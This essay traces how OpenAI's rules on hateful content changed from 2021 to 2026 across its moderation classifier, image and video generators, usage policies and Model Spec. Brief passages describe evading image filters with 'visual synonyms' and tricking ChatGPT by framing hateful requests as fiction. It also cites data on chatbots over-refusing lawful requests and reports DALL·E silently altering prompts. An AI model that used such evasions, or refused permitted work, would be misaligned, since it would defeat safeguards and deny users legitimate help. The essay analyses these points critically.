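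Listing an attribute does not guarantee that the classifier will detect even open abuse based on it. For caste, the classifier has to recognise the insults people use, including surnames, occupations and slurs that may look harmless to someone who doesn't know the caste system. It also has to avoid flagging neutral mentions. If most of its training examples containing "Dalit" were hateful, it could flag a Dalit doctor's description of herself, the same mistake it once made with "black women".

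No published figure shows how well the endpoint detects casteist insults. OpenAI reports a single score for hate, with no breakdown by attribute. If few of the test examples concern caste, a classifier could miss most of these insults and still score 0.79.

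## The rules for image and video generation

In April 2022, OpenAI began giving trusted users access to DALL·E 2, which made pictures from written prompts. DALL·E 2 had its own content policy, which banned hateful images but, like the API's 2021 content guidelines, did not list protected attributes.

### The DALL·E 2 hate clause

No copy of the policy from OpenAI's own site is readily available, but two enthusiasts reproduced it in a fan guide. According to rendo1 and luc (2022), in *DALL·E 2 Prompt Engineering Guide*, OpenAI asked users to avoid images that were not "G-rated" (the American film rating for all ages) or that could cause harm. The policy then named eleven categories. The hate category covered:

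- hateful symbols
- negative stereotypes
- "comparing certain groups to animals/objects"
- "otherwise expressing or promoting hate based on identity"

The copy in the guide is undated, so OpenAI may have edited the wording since April. A news report from the same year also mentions the ban on negative stereotypes, which supports the copy's accuracy.

The clause gave examples of hateful images but did not define "identity" or "certain groups". The 2021 rule for text gave no examples.

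OpenAI did not explain the difference, but it probably reflects how pictures convey hate. A reviewer can identify the claim in "Dalits are dirty" and the group it targets, but pictures convey hate without explicit claims. A swastika has its meaning by convention, a caricature insults people by exaggerating their features, and a drawing of a religious minority as rats degrades them. If the rule had covered only hateful statements, a user could have argued that it did not apply to such pictures.

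Naming symbols creates another difficulty, because a swastika can appear in a textbook illustration of Berlin in 1936 as well as on a neo-Nazi poster. The 2022 clause made no exception for textbook illustrations.

### Filters, training data and the July 2022 change

According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2* page, the system did not generate an image if its filters found that a prompt or uploaded picture might break the policy. In the help article *I received a warning while using DALL·E 2. Will I be banned?*, OpenAI acknowledged that the cautious filter would sometimes flag innocent prompts. The system suspended accounts automatically, and staff then reviewed each suspension and reversed the mistaken ones.

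OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) reported that users had made more than three million images by 18 May 2022. The system had flagged 0.05 per cent of them as possible violations, and reviewers confirmed 30 per cent of those, or about 450 images, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 is pretty compliant but who is responsible anyway*. These figures combine every category of violation, so they don't show how many images were hateful. They also leave out any violations the system missed.

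OpenAI had filtered the training data too, but not specifically for hate. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes classifiers for two kinds of image, graphic violence and sexual content. Staff wrote a specification for each category and collected a few hundred positive and negative examples to start training the classifiers. A racist caricature that was neither violent nor sexual could pass both filters.

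At launch, OpenAI described some of the risks in a document called *Risks and Limitations*. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm from AI, quotes the document's warning that models like DALL·E 2 could produce "deceptive and otherwise harmful content" without sufficient guardrails. A press article in the database quotes a less direct risk, that even a harmless preview could encourage others to invest in similar technology. The article described the limited preview as an improvement on the release of GPT-3, which OpenAI had given to commercial customers while scholars were still examining its biases.

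Early users of DALL·E 2 reported biased images, and in July 2022 OpenAI changed how the system handled prompts that described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "a doctor". In OpenAI's evaluation, users were 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change, according to *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*. Researchers noticed that the system seemed to be adding words such as "black" and "female" to prompts without telling users.

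The July change addressed stereotypes that appeared in images without users requesting them. The content policy restricted what users tried to make, so someone who asked for a picture of a doctor and got a white man every time had not broken it.

### DALL·E 3

OpenAI added DALL·E 3 to ChatGPT in October 2023. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the safety report for the model, shows that the company had started removing images of "some hate symbols" from the training data. It also loosened the broad filters for sex and violence and added narrower ones for specific categories, including hateful images. The broad sexual filter had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women, which made the model less likely to depict women.

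Removing symbols from the training data probably makes a model worse at drawing them, but a model can still combine ordinary things into a hateful picture. OpenAI therefore also used other checks. ChatGPT could refuse a request, the moderation classifier screened users' messages, blocklists caught particular words, and image classifiers could block the finished picture.

Checks on the prompt alone were easy to evade. Testers used what OpenAI calls visual synonyms, harmless words that produce a forbidden image, such as "red liquid" for blood. A user could describe the shape and colours of a Nazi flag without naming it. OpenAI's published evaluations covered sexualised images, public figures and demographic bias, but not hateful imagery, so they don't show how often such descriptions got past the checks.

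ChatGPT also rewrote prompts before sending them to DALL·E 3, partly to make the people in the pictures more diverse. In an early trial, they had been mostly white, young and female. OpenAI tested how well several rewriting methods followed its guidelines. The original instructions scored 60.8, revised instructions scored 64.0, and revised instructions with a second rewriting step scored up to 77.1. OpenAI launched with the 64.0 version because it also had to consider speed and the user's experience. Early versions of the rewriting sometimes added people to scenes that were not supposed to contain any.

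### The March 2025 rule on hateful symbols

On 25 March 2025 OpenAI replaced DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT with an image generator built into GPT-4o, the model that also generated ChatGPT's text answers. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) announced a "more permissive approach" to borderline cases than the DALL·E policies had taken. Users could now generate hateful symbols in a "critical, educational, or otherwise neutral context", as long as they did not "clearly praise or endorse extremist agendas".

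A teacher could therefore ask for a street in Nazi Berlin with swastikas on the buildings, but OpenAI still prohibited a recruitment poster with the same symbol. The word "neutral" makes the permission considerably wider than an exception for teaching, because it also covers images that neither criticise nor teach, such as a model aeroplane with its wartime markings. The word "clearly" also favours the user when an image's purpose is ambiguous. OpenAI kept stricter protections against extremist content for users it believed to be under 18. The Model Spec has its own exception for educational contexts.

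Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, explained the change that week in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). She wrote that a complete ban on symbols such as the swastika could prevent meaningful discussion, because they also appear in educational and cultural contexts. She said OpenAI would instead work on better ways to detect harmful uses.

Jang also argued more generally that employees of AI companies should not decide what other people may create, and that OpenAI had tended to give too much weight to hypothetical harm and too little to everyday benefits such as humour. She said that nobody sees the useful or enjoyable images that a ban prevents, and that better technical controls had made it easier to refuse particular harmful requests without refusing a whole subject.

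Some of ChatGPT's old refusals implied that protected attributes were offensive. For example, it used to reject requests to make someone's eyes "look more Asian" or to make a person heavier. TechCrunch found that the new generator carried out such requests. The same edits can be used to mock someone, and the system often can't detect this from the picture alone. OpenAI conceded that bullying in general may be apparent only to the person it targets.

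Press reaction was mixed. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI has opened the floodgates for ChatGPT to make previously banned images* listed hateful symbols and images that might reinforce stereotypes among the things now allowed. In *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT*, The Decoder doubted that Jang had given the whole explanation, and pointed to competition from xAI's more permissive image generator and to changing American attitudes towards content moderation. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) was more favourable and singled out Jang's argument about who should decide what people create.

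Jang expected OpenAI to be accused of lowering its safety standards. She replied that this accusation did not do justice to her colleagues' research, debates and concern for users. Her reply addresses the care OpenAI took, but it doesn't show whether the new generator produced more hateful images than DALL·E 3.

In OpenAI's tests, stricter refusals prevented more prohibited images but also blocked more acceptable requests. The company used 1,266 examples from human testers who had tried to obtain violent, abusive or hateful images. With only the filters on prompts and pictures, the system avoided prohibited output 91.4 per cent of the time and allowed 91.7 per cent of acceptable requests. When the chat model could also refuse, the system avoided prohibited output 95.2 per cent of the time but allowed only 79.5 per cent of acceptable requests. OpenAI gave no separate result for hate and no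 equivalent figures for DALL·E 3.

The addendum also measured bias in pictures of people whose race the prompt did not specify. When the prompt described one person, 67 per cent of the people shown were white, compared with 90 per cent for DALL·E 3. In another test, OpenAI checked that the generator did not change a person's race against the user's evident intention, using prompts such as "The founding fathers" and "A stereotypical Indian person". The new generator scored 97 per cent, compared with 92 per cent for DALL·E 3. OpenAI now treated unwanted diversity as an error too, and expected the model to fulfil a request for a stereotype accurately. This was compatible with the 2022 policy, which had banned only negative stereotypes, but the emphasis had changed.

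### Sora and hate in video

OpenAI released its video generator, Sora, in December 2024. The *Sora System Card* (2024) describes guidelines against content intended to promote "violence, hatred, or the suffering of others". The equivalent passage in the *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), published with the next version on 30 September 2025, refers to content intended to "incite violence or the suffering of others". The later passage omits "hatred", and "incite" is narrower than "promote". Both passages summarise the rules, so the change may not have affected enforcement.

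OpenAI continued to test for hate. In the Sora 2 evaluation, the "Extremism/Hate" category scored 96.82 per cent for blocking unsafe videos and 99.11 per cent for not blocking acceptable ones.

OpenAI had stricter rules for what appeared in Sora's social feed, where people could watch other users' videos. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies*, a guidance page last updated on 22 July 2025, prohibited content that "promotes or causes harm". Its examples for all images and videos included harassment and the glorification of terrorism, but not hate. For the feed alone, OpenAI said it would remove "content glorifying hatred or depression". By February 2026 this had become "Hateful content", listed next to "Extremist propaganda" in *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026). Neither page listed protected attributes.

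Critics found hateful Sora videos both on Sora and on Instagram. The campaign group Ekō tested Sora 2 with teenagers' accounts, and its *OpenAI's Sora 2 exposes teens to violent, racist and harmful content* reports that the feed recommended antisemitic and racist videos within minutes of sign-up. The Global Project Against Hate and Extremism's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Used To Spread Holocaust Denial and Glorify Hitler* describes Sora videos that users posted on Instagram. In one, a cartoon restaurant owner orders "six million" burgers and his cook replies that the whole country doesn't have even one million. The joke denies that six million Jews were murdered in the Holocaust, and the post received over 80,000 likes in six days.

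The group blamed OpenAI's usage policies, which prohibited "hate-based violence" but had no specific provision against hate speech based on race, religion or other attributes. It contrasted them with the rules of Meta, Instagram's owner, which name such attributes, including caste. Yet, as the group complained, the videos still spread on Instagram. As with caste, naming an attribute in the rules doesn't help if the filter misses the insult, and the burger joke contains no slur, symbol or mention of Jews. The group's evidence consists of examples, so it can't show how often Sora's filters failed.

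On 24 March 2026 OpenAI said it would close Sora, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reported. The app and website closed on 26 April, so the feed rules no longer apply to any product. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* set 24 September as the end date for developers' API access.

### Products and rules in late 2026

OpenAI's newest image generator is ChatGPT Images 2.5, which succeeded a version released in April 2026. Its users must follow the general usage policies. According to OpenAI's summary, the November 2026 changes to those policies did not concern images or hate. The latest readily available version of the guidance page dates from July 2025, and its general rules for images still make sense without Sora. The March 2025 addendum appears to be OpenAI's most recent detailed statement on hateful symbols in images.

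None of these texts names a protected attribute in a rule against hateful images. By contrast, Microsoft's policy for its Image Creator forbids content that attacks or excludes people because of traits such as race, religion, age or disability.

OpenAI nevertheless treats hate as a separate category when it tests its image generators. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports tests using prompts designed to produce prohibited images. In the hate category, the main model turned 87.7 per cent of the prompts into safe images, and the safeguards blocked another 11.9 per cent. The remaining 0.36 per cent produced a hateful image that a user would have seen, the same share as for the previous generator. For extremism, the share fell from 2.56 per cent to zero, but the percentages are consistent with a test of only 39 prompts, in which case the improvement would be a single image.

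The same evaluation has a category for other material the safeguards should catch, including religious satire. OpenAI's public guidance on images does not mention religious satire, so a cartoonist who read it would not learn that such a picture might be blocked.

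## The usage-policy rewrites of 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's usage policies date from 15 February 2023, when the company merged its use-case and content policies into one document for all users. ChatGPT was less than three months old, so the new document had to work for the general public as well as for developers. OpenAI has rewritten it four times since, and two of those rewrites, in January 2024 and October 2025, clearly changed the wording on hate.

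### The merged policy of 2023

A surviving copy of the February 2023 policy lists fourteen disallowed uses, one of which is "Generation of hateful, harassing, or violent content". The copy does not define hateful content, name any protected attributes or mention discrimination. The 2021 content guidelines had listed hate, harassment and violence as separate categories, each with a short definition.

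By the following January the policy had definitions again. The annexes to The Future of Free Speech's *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (2024), a think tank's study of six AI companies, reproduce the wording of 8 January 2024. Under the same heading, OpenAI prohibited:

- content that "expresses, incites, or promotes hate based on identity"
- threats, bullying or harassment aimed at "an individual"
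- praise or promotion of violence, and delight in other people's suffering or humiliation

The line on hate repeats the 2021 clause word for word, so "identity" was again the only indication of which groups the rule protected.

It is unclear when OpenAI added these lines. The changelog has no entry between February 2023 and January 2024, and the February entry mentions "more specific guidance" only for high-risk industries. The lines may have been there from the start, under headings that readers had to click to open, and the person who copied the page may have missed them.

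In *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2024) objected that none of the six companies they reviewed precisely defined whom its rules protected from hate speech. They judged the policies by the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, while acknowledging that it does not bind private companies. By that standard, restrictions on speech should be narrow and well defined, and "hate based on identity" is too broad and vague.

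OpenAI's clause had neither a list of characteristics nor examples, though some other companies' policies gave examples. Cohere's policy prohibited promoting hatred based on "characteristics like" race, disease, age and seven others. Anthropic's named six attributes and added "any other identifying trait". Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama criticised open-ended lists too, but this may be asking too much, since closed lists such as the moderation classifier's leave some groups out. OpenAI's policy recommended the Moderation endpoint to developers as a tool but did not adopt the endpoint's definition of hate.

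The researchers also argued that a chatbot's answer is less dangerous than a social media post, because at first only the person who asked for it can read it. Yet the AI companies' hate rules seemed even stricter than those of social media platforms. The researchers asked the chatbots for controversial but lawful arguments, for example against letting transgender women compete in women's tournaments. Most of the chatbots appeared heavily restricted, with refusals for more than 40 per cent of the prompts. The researchers call this evidence anecdotal and accept that other policies may have contributed, so it doesn't show that vague rules on hate caused the refusals.

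They had collected OpenAI's policy just in time, because OpenAI replaced it two days later.

### The four rules of January 2024

On 10 January 2024 OpenAI replaced the fourteen prohibitions with four rules that applied to every user. It added separate lists for developers and for people who built GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT. The website WiredWhite has a full copy of the four rules, which required users to obey the law, avoid using the service to harm themselves or others, avoid using its output to harm others, and respect OpenAI's safeguards.

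The wording on hate and discrimination was in the rule "Don't repurpose or distribute output from our services to harm others". Its examples of harm included sharing output to bully, harass or defame people, to "discriminate based on protected attributes", or to "promote violence, hatred or the suffering of others".

WiredWhite's copy is undated and unofficial, but other documents support parts of it. The Sora system card of December 2024 has almost the same phrase about violence, hatred and suffering as the copy. Press reports from January 2024 quote the words "develop or use weapons", which appear in the copy's rule against harming others.

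The known 2023 wording on hate did not mention discrimination, so adding it widened the rule considerably. A landlord who used OpenAI's tools to reject tenants for their foreign names could now break the rule even if the letter was polite. However, OpenAI did not list the protected attributes. Anti-discrimination laws list them, but the lists differ between countries, and the policy did not specify which law applied.

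OpenAI dropped the reference to identity from its rule on hatred without replacing it. Read literally, the rule now covered hatred of anyone, for any reason. But it covered only output that promoted hatred, whereas the 2023 text had also covered content that expressed it. For example, a poem about how much its author despises the French expresses hatred but may not promote it.

The largest change was probably in 2024, when the rule on hateful content began to apply only to users who repurposed or distributed the output. Under the 2023 policy, generating such content broke the rules even if nobody else saw it. Under the 2024 policy, a person who generated a racist rant and then deleted it had arguably broken no rule, unless the rant counted as using the service to harm someone. The change fits the argument that private chatbot answers need less regulation, but OpenAI can't have been responding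 to the report that made this argument, because it appeared the following month.

OpenAI described the rewrite as a simplification. EEDesignIt's *OpenAI Changes ‘Military and Warfare’ Usage Ban Wording* quotes OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix as saying the company wanted universal principles that were "easy to remember and apply". Felix added that ordinary people around the world now used OpenAI's tools and could build GPTs.

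His statement concerned a different deletion. Biddle (2024) reported in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* that the old policy had specifically banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The new policy still mentioned weapons but not warfare. Bai's description of the new rules as rephrased old ones is therefore incomplete. It is only partly right for hate, because the scope of that rule changed.

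Even so, the 2024 policy was detailed by the standards of its time. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, which compared the policies of 30 developers that spring, counted 46 prohibited uses in OpenAI's. Among companies that keep their models closed, only Anthropic prohibited more uses, with 69, and Cohere prohibited the same number as OpenAI. Twenty-one of the 30 policies explicitly banned discrimination, and 26 banned harassment or abuse.

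### The legal update of January 2025

OpenAI updated its "Universal Policies", the four rules, on 29 January 2025 "to clarify prohibitions under applicable laws", according to a one-sentence entry in its changelog. No full copy of this version is readily available, so its wording on hate is unconfirmed. The entry suggests that OpenAI mainly changed the rule about obeying the law and did not change the rule about output.

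The law in question was probably the European Union's AI Act, whose bans on certain uses of AI took effect on 2 February 2025, four days after the update. OpenAI's *A Primer on the EU AI Act* (2024) had introduced customers to the banned uses the previous summer. OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act’s Prohibited Practices Requirements* lists them and tells customers not to use the company's services for any of them. The banned uses include social scoring, some kinds of facial recognition, and predicting from someone's profile alone that they will commit a crime, but not hateful content.

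A later document also suggests that the rule about output remained after the update. In July 2025 OpenAI told users of its image and video tools not to generate content to "harass, defame, promote violence, or sexualize children", four examples that also appear in the 2024 rule. The 2025 instruction does not mention hatred or discrimination, but it only gives examples, so the omission is not evidence that OpenAI had already dropped either from the policy.

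### "Hate-based violence" since October 2025

The policy in force from 29 October 2025 replaced the four rules with prohibitions grouped under the headings "Protect people", "Respect privacy", "Keep minors safe" and "Empower people". Two prohibitions under "Protect people" replaced the old wording on hate. Users may not use OpenAI's services for "threats, intimidation, harassment, or defamation", or for "terrorism or violence, including hate-based violence".

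OpenAI's rewrite kept the 2024 rule's bans on harassment and defamation but dropped its bans on promoting hatred and on discriminating based on protected attributes. The word "discrimination" does not appear in the new text. In the changelog, OpenAI described the rewrite as "a universal set of policies across OpenAI products and services", a description that mentions neither deletion.

The phrase "hate-based violence" follows the word "including", so it names one example of the violence that the rule already prohibits. Someone who uses ChatGPT to plan an attack on a synagogue breaks the rule whatever the motive, and would still break it if OpenAI deleted the phrase. The phrase does not cover hateful content unrelated to violence.

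The rest of the policy does not name protected attributes either. The privacy rules refer to "personal traits" and "sensitive attributes" where they restrict the classification of people, but do not list them. The most specific mention of a trait is in the rules on minors, which prohibit shaming children for their body type or appearance.

This text barely changed over the following year. ConductAtlas (2026) compared its captures from June and July 2026 and found differences only in the shape of the apostrophes. The version in force since 20 November 2026 contains both prohibitions word for word. OpenAI's changelog entry for that version covers model training, children, high-stakes uses, national security and companies that resell access to its models, but does not mention hate.

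### Four cases under three versions

The four cases in the table are invented. A user asks ChatGPT for a racist joke to post in a group chat, a pamphlet that calls the followers of a religion subhuman, a letter that threatens to burn down a mosque, or an advert for warehouse staff that tells Romanians not to apply. The table shows whether the user would break the usage policies, not whether ChatGPT would agree to write the text.

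| Case | 2023 definitions | January 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist joke | Prohibited if it expresses hate | Prohibited if it promotes hatred and the user shares it | No specific rule; prohibited if it harasses someone |
| Pamphlet calling a religion's followers subhuman | Prohibited | Prohibited if the user distributes it | No specific rule; may be harassment or intimidation |
| Threat against a mosque | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |
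| Job advert excluding a nationality | No specific rule; prohibited if illegal | Prohibited if nationality is a protected attribute | No specific rule; prohibited if illegal |

All three versions prohibit the threatening letter to a congregation, and the latest does so most directly. The 2023 rule on threats covered only threats to "an individual", which doesn't fit a letter to a whole congregation well, but the ban on promoting violence also covered the letter. The 2024 version prohibited using the service to injure others or destroy property. The 2026 version prohibits threats without limiting whom they target, and also prohibits violence and the destruction of property.

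OpenAI seems most willing to act when violence is involved. *Our commitment to community safety* says the company may revoke access when it detects someone trying to use its tools to plan or carry out violence. The document's summary of the usage policies lists "terrorism or violence" and then weapons, without mentioning "hate-based violence". That omission would make sense if the phrase added nothing to the ban on violence.

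A pamphlet that calls people subhuman because of their religion is a clear example of hate "based on identity," so a user who asked ChatGPT to write one broke the 2023 policy as soon as it produced the text. Under the 2024 rule, the user would have broken the policy only by distributing the pamphlet.

The 2026 policy does not prohibit the pamphlet itself. OpenAI could treat it as intimidation if the user put it through local believers' letterboxes, or as use for violence if it urged readers to attack them. OpenAI could also treat it as harassment. The pamphlet would fit the Moderation endpoint's definition of harassment, but the usage policies do not define the term. Defamation is a less likely basis because it normally concerns identifiable people or organisations, not all followers of a religion.

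Local law might also affect what OpenAI allows. The 2026 policy prohibits "illicit activities", and some countries, including Germany, punish incitement to hatred against religious groups. OpenAI's *Report Content*, a page with a complaint form, says the usage policies apply globally but the company can also remove or restrict content under local laws. OpenAI could therefore treat the same pamphlet differently in Berlin and in Chicago.

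Even the 2023 text left room for argument about jokes. A user could say that a joke about a stereotype was meant to amuse and did not express hate. Reviewers could reply that it celebrated other people's humiliation, which the line on violence also prohibited. In 2024, a joke broke the rules only if the user shared it and it promoted hatred, which is harder to show for a single joke.

Under the 2026 text, much depends on who receives the joke. Sending it to a Black colleague every morning is harassment, but none of the prohibitions clearly applies to posting it once among friends who all find it funny. Of the four cases, the joke is the one a user can most confidently say the current policy permits.

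A job advert can exclude Romanians in civil language, so the 2023 ban on hateful content did not cover it. A user who generated one would have broken the policy only if the advert was illegal where it appeared, because the policy also banned illegal activity. Only the 2024 rule was written for this kind of case. But OpenAI did not specify whether nationality was a protected attribute, although its moderation classifier had treated it as one since 2022.

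In 2026 the user's main concern is again the law. Many countries prohibit such adverts, with exceptions for some jobs, and a prohibited advert would probably count as an illicit activity, which the policy forbids. The policy also forbids using OpenAI's services to interfere with people's "exercise of human rights", which could include equal access to work. The clause on high-stakes actions applies to employment only where no human reviews what the system does, so an employer who reads the advert before posting it probably complies with that clause.

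OpenAI also reserves the right to withhold access where it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users "or anyone else". It could use this right against the person who wrote the pamphlet, and perhaps against the others. But users cannot tell from it in advance whether they will lose their account over a particular joke or advert.

### A narrower prohibition or a shorter text

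The October 2025 rewrite may have been meant to allow more. OpenAI explicitly banned promoting hatred for years and now does not. It could easily have kept that ban in a list that includes gambling and "unsolicited safety testing". The policy's introduction also commits the company to "intellectual freedom" and says it updates its rules partly to ensure they are "not overly restrictive". The Global Project Against Hate and Extremism read the rewrite as more permissive when it complained that OpenAI had no specific provision against hate speech.

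The history of the military ban gives some support to this reading. In January 2024 OpenAI presented the ban's removal as part of a simplification, but its November 2026 policy openly supports national security uses, subject to OpenAI's approval and other conditions. The comparison is limited because governments are valuable customers and there is no similar market for hateful content. The closest parallel for hate is the March 2025 decision to allow hateful symbols in images, but it still excluded images that clearly praised extremism.

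On the other reading, OpenAI shortened the policy and left the detail to its other documents. In the new text, OpenAI calls the usage policies "just one way" of setting expectations. The online version links to the announcement of the Model Spec, in the passage on intellectual freedom, and to the guide for the Moderation endpoint, with its eight attributes. The Model Spec already banned hateful content when OpenAI rewrote the policy. According to *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, rules for a model's behaviour are generally broader than rules for users, because developers train models to avoid many things they would not punish a customer for requesting.

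Inflection had already divided its rules in a similar way. Annexes from The Future of Free Speech show that in January 2024 it told users of its chatbot Pi not to generate "hateful or discriminatory content", without listing any attributes. A separate page on Pi's own conduct listed eleven, including caste and immigration status. Inflection still kept the ban in its rules for users, whereas OpenAI's current policy contains neither such a ban nor a list of attributes.

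The main weakness of the second reading is that the Model Spec and the classifier's definitions don't bind users, so a ban that exists only there can't replace one in the usage policies. OpenAI's sharing and publication policy does have a binding rule, which still lists "hateful content" as a forbidden topic for books and stories written partly with the API. That rule covers only published writing, and it refers readers to a "Content Policy" that OpenAI merged into the usage policies in 2023.

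The published prohibition is therefore narrower for users than it was, whatever OpenAI intended. OpenAI also did not have to be so brief to keep up with its competitors. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Muir, Burnat and Joinson, 2026) compared the terms of five providers, including OpenAI, as of November 2025 and found substantial variation in how strict and specific the restrictions were.

The policy rewrites alone don't show whether OpenAI now tolerates more hateful use. The best evidence would be the number of accounts it suspended for hateful content before and after October 2025, but *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* points out that developers rarely disclose how they enforce their policies.

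One clause in the usage policies does give the Model Spec some indirect force against users. It prohibits "circumventing our safeguards", and a model trained to refuse hateful requests is presumably one of those safeguards. If ChatGPT refuses to write the pamphlet and the user then tricks it, such as by disguising the request as dialogue for a novel, OpenAI can act against the user for the trick without having to decide whether the pamphlet is harassment. The clause doesn't apply if ChatGPT writes the pamphlet at the first request, because the user hasn't circumvented anything.

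## The rules on hate for the model's own answers

OpenAI's instructions for the model's own answers determine whether ChatGPT should write a hateful pamphlet. The company published these instructions as guidelines for human reviewers in February 2023, and has published them in successive versions of the Model Spec since May 2024.

### The reviewer guidelines of 2023

In its guidelines, OpenAI told the people who rated the model's sample answers to reject hate "based on a protected characteristic". The model learned to write more answers like those they rated highly, so the rule affected it only through their many separate ratings.

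The phrase is similar to "based on identity", the wording of the hate ban in OpenAI's 2021 content guidelines, but it is narrower. For example, supporting a football club could be part of someone's identity, though few people would call it a protected characteristic. Neither phrase lists any characteristics, so reviewers still had to decide whether caste or age counted.

### A default in May 2024

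In the first Model Spec, OpenAI put its guidance on hate among the default behaviours, under the title "Encourage fairness and kindness, and discourage hate". The defaults described what the model should do if nobody had told it otherwise. The other two parts of the Spec were rules, which neither developers nor users could override, and objectives. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces the objectives, which were to assist developers and users, benefit humanity and reflect well on OpenAI.

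A company that trains football stewards to deal with racist abuse might want the model to play an abusive fan. Because the guidance on hate was a default, the company could instruct the model to drop it for the exercise. A rule would have needed an exception to allow this.

A developer who wanted a racist chatbot for its own sake could have given the same instruction. The usage policies of the time still prohibited distributing output to promote hatred, and the third objective included respect for social norms and the law. But OpenAI had not ranked its objectives, as Mowshowitz points out, so it was unclear how much weight the model should give to social norms when they conflicted with what a developer wanted.

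The 2024 title was also more ambitious than anything OpenAI has since written about hate, because a model that encourages kindness is trying to influence the user. OpenAI moved away from this aim in the next version, which told the model never to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda. OpenAI wrote there that "the goal of an AI assistant is to assist humanity, not to shape it". OpenAI kept an exception for fundamental violations of human rights. If a user asks whether genocide is justified or slavery should be legal, the model should clearly answer that these are wrong.

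### The February 2025 prohibition

On 12 February 2025 OpenAI replaced the default with a prohibition, "Avoid hateful content directed at protected groups". The model must not generate hateful content targeting "protected groups (race, religion, gender, sexual orientation, disability, etc.)". Hateful content includes slurs, insults and any language that demeans or dehumanises.

Under this clause, the model should refuse to write a leaflet that calls members of a religion vermin, because religion is on the list and the comparison dehumanises them. It is less certain that the clause covers insults about caste or nationality, which the Model Spec's list could include only under "etc." The moderation classifier's closed list names both.

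The list contains attributes rather than particular groups, so it protects majorities as well as minorities. OpenAI illustrated the clause with three requests. In one, a user wants new ways to taunt a gay schoolmate. The other two target groups that are majorities in the United States. One user asks for reasons to put Christians into camps, and another wants a roommate advert that says "No white people".

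OpenAI gave the clause the highest authority level, then called Platform, so developers and users could no longer override it. The company said it set rules at this level only where it believed the broad range of developers and users needed them. Most of these rules were meant to prevent catastrophic risks, direct physical harm, breaches of the law or attempts to undermine the chain of command. A racist joke usually causes none of these, so OpenAI must have had another reason for putting hate at the top level, but it did not give one in the clause.

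The model may still refer to or depict hateful content in "critical, analytical, or otherwise educational contexts", as long as it does not endorse or legitimise it. A history teacher can therefore ask for a sample of wartime propaganda. The 2021 content guidelines left such requests to a reviewer's judgment. The company that trains stewards could reasonably claim the same exception.

Novelists have a weaker claim to an exception. OpenAI made one for "creative" contexts in the neighbouring clause on erotica and gore, but did not mention them in the clause on hate. Elsewhere it tells the model to help with role-play and creative work without imposing an objective point of view, but that instruction has only user-level authority, so it can't override the ban. If a novelist wants a racist character to speak convincingly, the model has to decide whether the speech is "critical" or "analytical",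 and it may be neither.

### Insults that users can request

The next clause, "Don't engage in abuse", covers "gratuitous abuse, harassment, or negativity toward individuals". It has user-level authority, so users can override it by explicitly asking for abuse in a suitable context. In OpenAI's example, a short, balding computer science professor asks the model to roast him, and the model would violate the Spec by refusing. If a user only complains that a colleague types slowly, the model should sympathise with the user but not mock the colleague.

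Users can override this clause, but not to get hateful content. In its title for the professor's request, OpenAI specifies that the roast is based on "non-protected characteristics". If he used a wheelchair and asked for jokes about that, he would be asking for insults about a disability, and his consent would not override a rule at the highest level. The model could perhaps write a friendly joke about the wheelchair if it did not consider the joke demeaning, but OpenAI gives no example of one.

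The two clauses are easy to confuse. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists both among the platform rules, although the Spec itself labels the abuse clause "User". The difference matters most to developers, who can, for example, have the model insult users' haircuts in a comedy app but not their religion.

Some insults fall outside both clauses. A rant against chess players, for example, targets neither a protected group nor an individual. The Moderation endpoint would classify the rant as harassment under its current definition, but the Model Spec doesn't obviously prohibit the model from writing it.

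### Translating and classifying hateful text

The transformation exception lets the model translate, paraphrase, summarise, classify or correct restricted or sensitive text that the user has supplied, even if it would not be allowed to write the result unprompted. This covers hateful text, because the hate clause is in the Spec's section on sensitive content. For example, a forum moderator in Warsaw can paste in an abusive Hindi post and ask for a Polish translation and a view on whether the post is racist.

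OpenAI argues that a user who already has the text gains little from such help, which many simpler tools can provide. It also argues that moderators and people who label data have legitimate uses for it. The argument that the user gains little suits dangerous information, such as a drug recipe, better than propaganda, because translating a hateful leaflet lets more people read it even if the user learns nothing new.

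OpenAI's limits bar the model from adding new disallowed material, filling in missing parts, or retrieving a text from a link or title. The model may change text but not carry out prohibited actions, and all its other rules still apply. If a user says the leaflet's translation is meant to frighten families out of their homes, the separate ban on helping with illicit behaviour should stop the model from translating it. OpenAI also says that, outside the model, it may block requests or monitor unusual activity.

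The rules could also limit research on hate. OpenAI allows no "good cause" exception, so the model should not supply new disallowed material even for apparently legitimate research. Yet OpenAI's own researchers used synthetic examples to help train the moderation classifier. If a developer in Mumbai asked for a thousand invented insults to Dalits to train a better filter, the text would support two readings. The developer could argue that the hate clause allows the insults because the context is analytical, and OpenAI could reply that they are new hateful content for a good cause.

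### What had changed by October 2025

The version of 27 October 2025 has the same open list of attributes and the same transformation exception. OpenAI changed the condition for depicting hateful content, the recommended answers and the examples. It had also published versions on 11 April and in September that year, so some of these changes may be older than October. September is the more likely date for most of them, because in its notes for that month OpenAI mentions clearer language on the limits of the model's answers and a move from refusals to "safe completion", in which the model declines the harmful part of a request and helps with the rest.

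| Request | Recommended answer, February 2025 | Recommended answer, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| New taunts for a gay schoolmate | Refusal | No taunts about identity, but an offer of playful jokes that put nobody down |
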